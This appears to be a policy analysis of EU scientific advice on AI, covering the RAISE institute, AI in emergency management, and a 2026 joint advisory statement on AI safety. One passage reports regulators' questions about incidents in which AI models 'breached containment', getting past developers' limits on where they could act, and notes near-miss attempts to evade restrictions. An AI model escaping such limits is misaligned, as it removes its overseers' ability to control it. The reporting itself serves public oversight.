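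The pledges could give scientists better tools long before any gigafactory opens. But the Mechanism's one-page summary of the opinion, from August 2024, describes EDIRAS as a way to counter the dominance of a few corporations over AI infrastructure. Free access to those corporations' models does little to counter that dominance and may deepen dependence on them. The Commission requires pledges to show sustained support beyond a company's direct commercial interests, and will review the scheme every year.

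RAISE's future after 2027 depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion that includes a new edition of Horizon Europe, according to the European Parliament's *Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2028–2034* (2025). The Commission wants to expand RAISE under that programme and add a "moonshot" on the next generation of AI. It promised in the strategy to aim for "significant and dedicated financial support", but didn't name a sum. Research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva was still discussing the planned programme with Czech ministers in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU debates funding future for AI and start-ups at Prague talks* (2026).

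### Advice and action compared

| The Advisors' proposal | What the EU did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed institute with computing, cloud, data and experts | RAISE, a virtual institute linking existing laboratories and computers | Changed |
| Council to fund AI in all sciences | Ordinary Horizon Europe calls; plans for an academic advisory board | Absent |
| Body to monitor AI in research, including its risks | RAISE Observatory; a hub to evaluate scientific AI models, due in 2027 | Changed |
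| AI models and tools for science | Calls for foundation models (€30 million) and laboratory automation (€32 million) | Adopted |
| Fair access to good data | "Data Labs" to link and clean datasets, still in preparation | Adopted |
| Training | Doctoral networks (€30 million) and a self-assessment tool for researchers' skills | Adopted |
| Green AI | No specific action in the strategy; a RAISE working group whose remit includes "frugal AI" | Absent |
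| Tools against misuse, such as bioweapon development | No specific action in the strategy | Absent |

"Adopted" means only that the Commission has taken on the task. For example, applications to design a Data Lab for science are open until February 2027, according to the Israel Innovation Authority.

Leaving out the council is probably the most damaging change. The Advisors wanted funding that could adapt as the technology changed, and Horizon Europe is bad at this. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said at the Copenhagen launch that some projects still running were ones the EU had defined before ChatGPT existed, and that the researchers had little freedom to change course. Zaharieva has said she wants to let scientists change course mid-project, which would provide some of the flexibility without a council.

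The other common complaint is about scale. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes the annual *State of AI* report, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". That range is too wide to be much more than an impression, but €107 million is about 0.1% of Horizon Europe's €93.5 billion. Benaich also said that after three sessions on RAISE he still didn't know what it was in concrete terms, and Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". University groups were friendlier, but they too asked for much more money after the pilot.

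The Commission plans to monitor measures of how fast scientists take up AI, such as the number of publications, scientific foundation models, datasets and start-ups. The Advisors also wanted regular reports on harm, such as irreproducible results and misuse. The evaluation hub will cover only part of this, by testing how well scientific models perform and whether researchers can trust them.

The gap on misuse is harder to excuse. The Commission acknowledges in the strategy that better AI models for biology increase the risk of misuse and need special safeguards, but for guidance it refers developers of general-purpose models to the AI Act and its code of practice. The Act exempts specialised biology models that a laboratory builds purely for research.

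### How much did the advice cause?

The Commission gives the Mechanism some credit for the strategy. It cites SAPEA's review in the first footnote and describes the strategy in a later one as "informed by" the Mechanism's recommendations. It goes a little further on a web page reproduced in the Western Balkans Info Hub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Science*, saying that Europe's approach "builds upon" the advice.

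The strategy also cites many other sources, including the reports by Mario Draghi on European competitiveness and Enrico Letta on the single market, a study by the Joint Research Centre, and consultations with researchers and other interested groups. Even where the strategy closely resembles the opinion, the Commission sometimes credits someone else. The Advisors recommended a monitoring system and flexible funding in March 2024. But the Commission attributes the idea of a monitoring system to the Heitor report, a 2024 review of EU research policy, and supports its case for flexible funding with an exercise in which governments compared their national policies. The documents don't show whether officials first got these ideas from the Advisors and then cited the most recent source, or whether many experts were proposing the same things.

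On computing, the Advisors can claim little. The Commission proposed the AI Factories in January 2024, two months before they finished the opinion.

The case for the Advisors' influence is stronger for the institute's design. Von der Leyen had invoked CERN, which suggests a single large laboratory, but the Commission ended up with a distributed network, as the Advisors had urged. The Commission also had other reasons to prefer a network. A virtual institute is much cheaper and avoids a dispute between governments over where to build it. National governments also provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU, so the Commission would have needed their cooperation anyway. The advice probably made a distributed design easier to defend and helped establish AI in science as a separate policy area, but something like RAISE might well have come about without it.

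Any effect the advice had was on research policy. The EU reached political agreement on the AI Act in 2023, according to the timeline in the European Research Executive Agency's *Research and Artificial Intelligence*, and the Advisors treated the Act's exemption for research as settled. The strategy does not change the law, but the Commission promises to examine how the exemption works for spin-offs, which are companies founded by researchers to sell what they have developed in the laboratory.

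## Later advice on AI in crises and on AI safety (December 2025 to November 2026)

The Mechanism's next advice on AI was for people who handle disasters. The Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which organises EU help when a disaster overwhelms a country, asked about the "characteristics, opportunities and risks" of using AI to prepare for and respond to crises, and about ways to reduce the risks. The Centre is part of the Commission's department for civil protection and humanitarian aid, which the Mechanism had already advised on crisis management in 2022. SAPEA responded with *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, published on 11 December 2025.

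This question was more neutral than the 2023 request on AI in science, because it didn't assume that emergency services should use more AI. The working group still wrote a chapter on getting practitioners to adopt AI, although it warned them against trusting AI too much.

### A review in under six months

Tina Comes, who studies decision-making in disasters at the German Aerospace Center and TU Delft, chaired a group of eight. The group finished its work in less than six months, whereas a full review usually takes nine to 12. To save time, SAPEA kept the group small and the search narrow, and gave priority to recent publications on AI. SAPEA also published its Cardiff team's narrative review, which summarises recent review papers. A narrative review allows more freedom in choosing studies than a systematic one.

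The group decided not to assess products, because any list would soon be out of date. It also declined to give each use of AI a general maturity score, because a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another where the water behaves differently, there are fewer sensors or the historical records are worse. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves officials to apply the group's criteria themselves when deciding whether to buy a particular tool.

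Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues (2025) followed the review with a six-page statement on behalf of all seven Advisors, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management*, rather than a full scientific opinion. PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* lists a formal technical assessment of the risks of crisis-management AI tools among the recommendations. Nobody had yet comprehensively assessed those risks for the EU as a whole.

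### Where AI helps in a disaster

SAPEA concluded that AI does best on standardised tasks with a lot of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. It can monitor the environment, support early warnings, assess damage from satellite images and sort through social media posts. It does poorly in very varied or new situations that lack suitable training data. The group also thought that AI was unsuited to moral choices and trade-offs.

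Floods illustrate these limits. A model trained on years of rainfall and river levels can forecast a flood before the water rises. Forecasters can compare each prediction with what the river did, so they find out fairly quickly whether the model works. Once the flood has started, another model can outline the flooded area from satellite images much faster than a human analyst. But the images don't show how many people are trapped without safe drinking water, which is what rescuers most need to know. Rescuers may have to combine the map with phone calls, reports from the ground and local knowledge, and some of these sources may fail if the power goes out.

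Suppose the flood comes from an attack on a dam, in a valley that has never flooded before. A model trained on ordinary floods has few relevant examples, and its forecast could be badly wrong without showing any more uncertainty than usual. If there are too few boats, somebody has to choose between a hospital with 40 patients and a village with 200 residents. AI could estimate how long each rescue would take, but the choice also depends on how much weight to give to frailty, the number of people and the danger to the crews. SAPEA wants people to make that decision and be accountable for it.

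Some of these limits will probably last longer than others. Better models and more data could improve forecasts for unusual floods, so that part of the 2025 conclusion may soon be out of date. The objection to letting AI make moral choices depends much less on what AI can do, because the people it leaves behind can't hold even a very capable system responsible.

SAPEA defines an emergency as a serious situation of a kind that happens fairly regularly, so professionals can prepare for it. It defines a crisis as a situation that threatens the basic values or functioning of a society and forces people to act under deep uncertainty. By those definitions, the evidence for AI is much better for emergencies than for crises, although SAPEA uses the two words flexibly in the review.

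The quality of the evidence also varies by task. Weather forecasters can check a prediction against measurements, but there is no equally objective measure of a community's vulnerability or resilience. Crisis researchers lack medicine's long tradition of randomised trials. So it is much easier to test whether AI improves flood forecasts than whether it helps a command centre make better decisions.

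### Supervised tests and shared data

SAPEA's policy options include benchmarks for crisis AI, training for responders and clearer legal responsibility in operations involving several countries or private companies. ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach* also describes "sandboxes", controlled environments where developers and emergency services can test a system under supervision before they rely on it. They could, for instance, replay an old flood hour by hour, give the system only the data available at each point and compare its warnings with what happened.

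Such tests would catch many failures using few resources, especially if they covered several river basins. They would reveal less about a type of disaster that nobody has seen. A test in calm conditions may also make human supervision look easier than it would be in a crisis, since SAPEA notes that time pressure and uncertainty change how people process information and make them prone to biases.

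The other main proposal is a European "data preparedness framework", with common standards and sharing rules that governments agree on before a disaster. Comes told ALLEA that "crises cross borders, but data is managed at the national level". If two countries on the same river record water levels in different formats, someone has to reconcile the records before training a model on both. Agreeing in advance who may see personal data, such as the addresses of people who need help to evacuate, would also avoid legal disputes during a flood.

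This looks like the more valuable of the two proposals, because the data would be useful even to agencies that never buy an AI system. However, common standards can't fill gaps where nobody took measurements. Developers sometimes fill such gaps with artificial data. SAPEA sees uses for this but warns against using too much of it, because generative models can get worse when developers repeatedly train them on generated material.

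### The joint statement on AI safety

On 16 November 2026 the Advisors and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies issued a joint statement on the risks of AI in general. The Group gives the Commission independent advice on ethics, on request or on its own initiative. Like the Advisors, it has a secretariat and a separate body that gathers evidence for it. Two months earlier it had published a statement on combining AI with data about the brain and nervous system, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026).

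In the joint statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that traditional guard rails "no longer suffice". They consider AI exceptional in how fast it develops and how many parts of life it affects. AI systems are also becoming more capable and autonomous, and governments, businesses and essential services increasingly depend on them.

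AI is developing fast, so rules written for one generation of models may not fit the next. Autonomy weakens any safeguard that relies on a person checking each step. Dependence on AI makes it harder to switch off a faulty system, because a hospital or power company may no longer have another way to do the work. These are reasons to expect safeguards to fail, but they don't by themselves establish which ones have failed.

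Recent incidents at AI companies provide more direct evidence. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model "breached containment", meaning it got past its developer's limits on where it could act. It also asked whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

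### Four recommendations

The two groups first recommend keeping existing law strong and enforcing the AI Act, while updating the rules as the technology changes. This is consistent with their claim about guard rails if they see current law as necessary but not enough. The EU has been more confident in public. In AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), it insists that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans.

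The EU had already loosened part of the Act by then. In May 2026 a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery and its AI safety components from the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers uncertain about their protection for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record to show why. They also fear that the EU will narrow the definition of a "safety component" further. The joint statement's advice to avoid "any compromising of existing legislation" applies directly to both issues, but it came six months too late to prevent the change.

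The second recommendation is to set the pace by risk. Low-risk applications could move faster, while systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards. Considering autonomy and reversibility is useful because the AI Act classifies most systems by their purpose. An AI assistant that drafts letters for a hospital and an agent that can delete the hospital's records might both count as office software, but staff can correct a bad letter far more easily than recover lost records.

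The Commission's president had already called for pacing in September, as Euronews reported in *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The same month, 21 countries and the Commission asked for mandatory tests of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). So the Advisors and the ethics group mostly gave scientific backing to a policy that politicians already favoured, and added that it should cover deployment as well as development.

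The third recommendation is that Europe should be able to judge which AI systems are risky without relying on the companies and foreign actors that develop them. The EU has some of the necessary staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. But evaluators also need access to the models. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and an agency that relies on such offers can test only what a company chooses to show it. Independent evaluation would therefore require a legal right of access that the authorities actually use. It would also require enough computing power to run the tests, and Europe is short of computing power.

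The fourth recommendation is for a safety "ecosystem", with continuous monitoring, incident reports, independent evaluations and international cooperation. The two groups want developers and authorities to learn from near misses as well as from accidents. Near misses are useful because serious accidents are rare, and a model's failed attempt to get around a restriction may reveal the same weakness as a successful one. But companies have little reason to report embarrassing events that did no visible harm, unless the law requires them to or protects them when they do.

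### How much weight the statement deserves

The statement seems to rest on the two groups' own judgement. Its abstract cites no SAPEA review, and SAPEA's reviews on AI had covered research and crisis management, not the safety of advanced models in general. Readers therefore can't trace its main claims to a survey of the evidence, as they can with the 2024 opinion on AI in science. Because the Advisors are generalists, their agreement is also weaker evidence about AI than agreement among specialists would be.

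How much this matters depends on the recommendation. Putting safety before speed is largely a question of values, and an ethics group and senior scientists can reasonably advise on that without a literature search. Whether existing safeguards work and which tests would predict a model's behaviour are factual questions that a SAPEA review could have helped to answer, though a full review might have come too late to be useful.

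In the 2024 opinion, the Advisors concentrated on getting AI to more scientists, and misuse was a minor concern. In 2026, by contrast, they and the ethics group called safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. Part of the difference comes from the 2023 request, which was about uptake. The membership had also changed, and none of the three Advisors who led the 2024 opinion were among the seven behind the crisis statement. The worry about depending on a few large companies appears in both documents.

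The statement seems to have drawn little public response in its first weeks. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission's news page called the joint statement an unusual step for the two groups. DG Humana, a small American nonprofit, takes no position on the law but asks whose agency the advisers want to protect. It gives the hypothetical example of a housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check an AI's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds each, and can't see what the system left out. She has the power to change the ranking but can't use it well, and the applicants have no say.

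This is a good objection to relying on human oversight as a general safeguard, and it applies even more in disasters, when people have less time and worse data. Requiring a person to approve each decision achieves little unless that person has the time, information and authority to refuse.

### Other scientific advice on AI

The AI Act has its own scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026 to help enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Their work includes warning of systemic risks and contributing questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Academies also publish reports outside SAPEA, in which they choose the subject and can make their own recommendations. The European science and medical academies did this in September 2026 with EASAC's *AI in European Healthcare*.

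EASAC and FEAM had worked on the healthcare report since 2024, with 22 scientists. They want health systems to treat AI like any other medical measure, by proving that it benefits patients, understanding its risks and monitoring it in use. Like the crisis group, they recommend sandboxes, but they put more emphasis on patients, who they say should get meaningful explanations and a way to seek redress when AI harms them.
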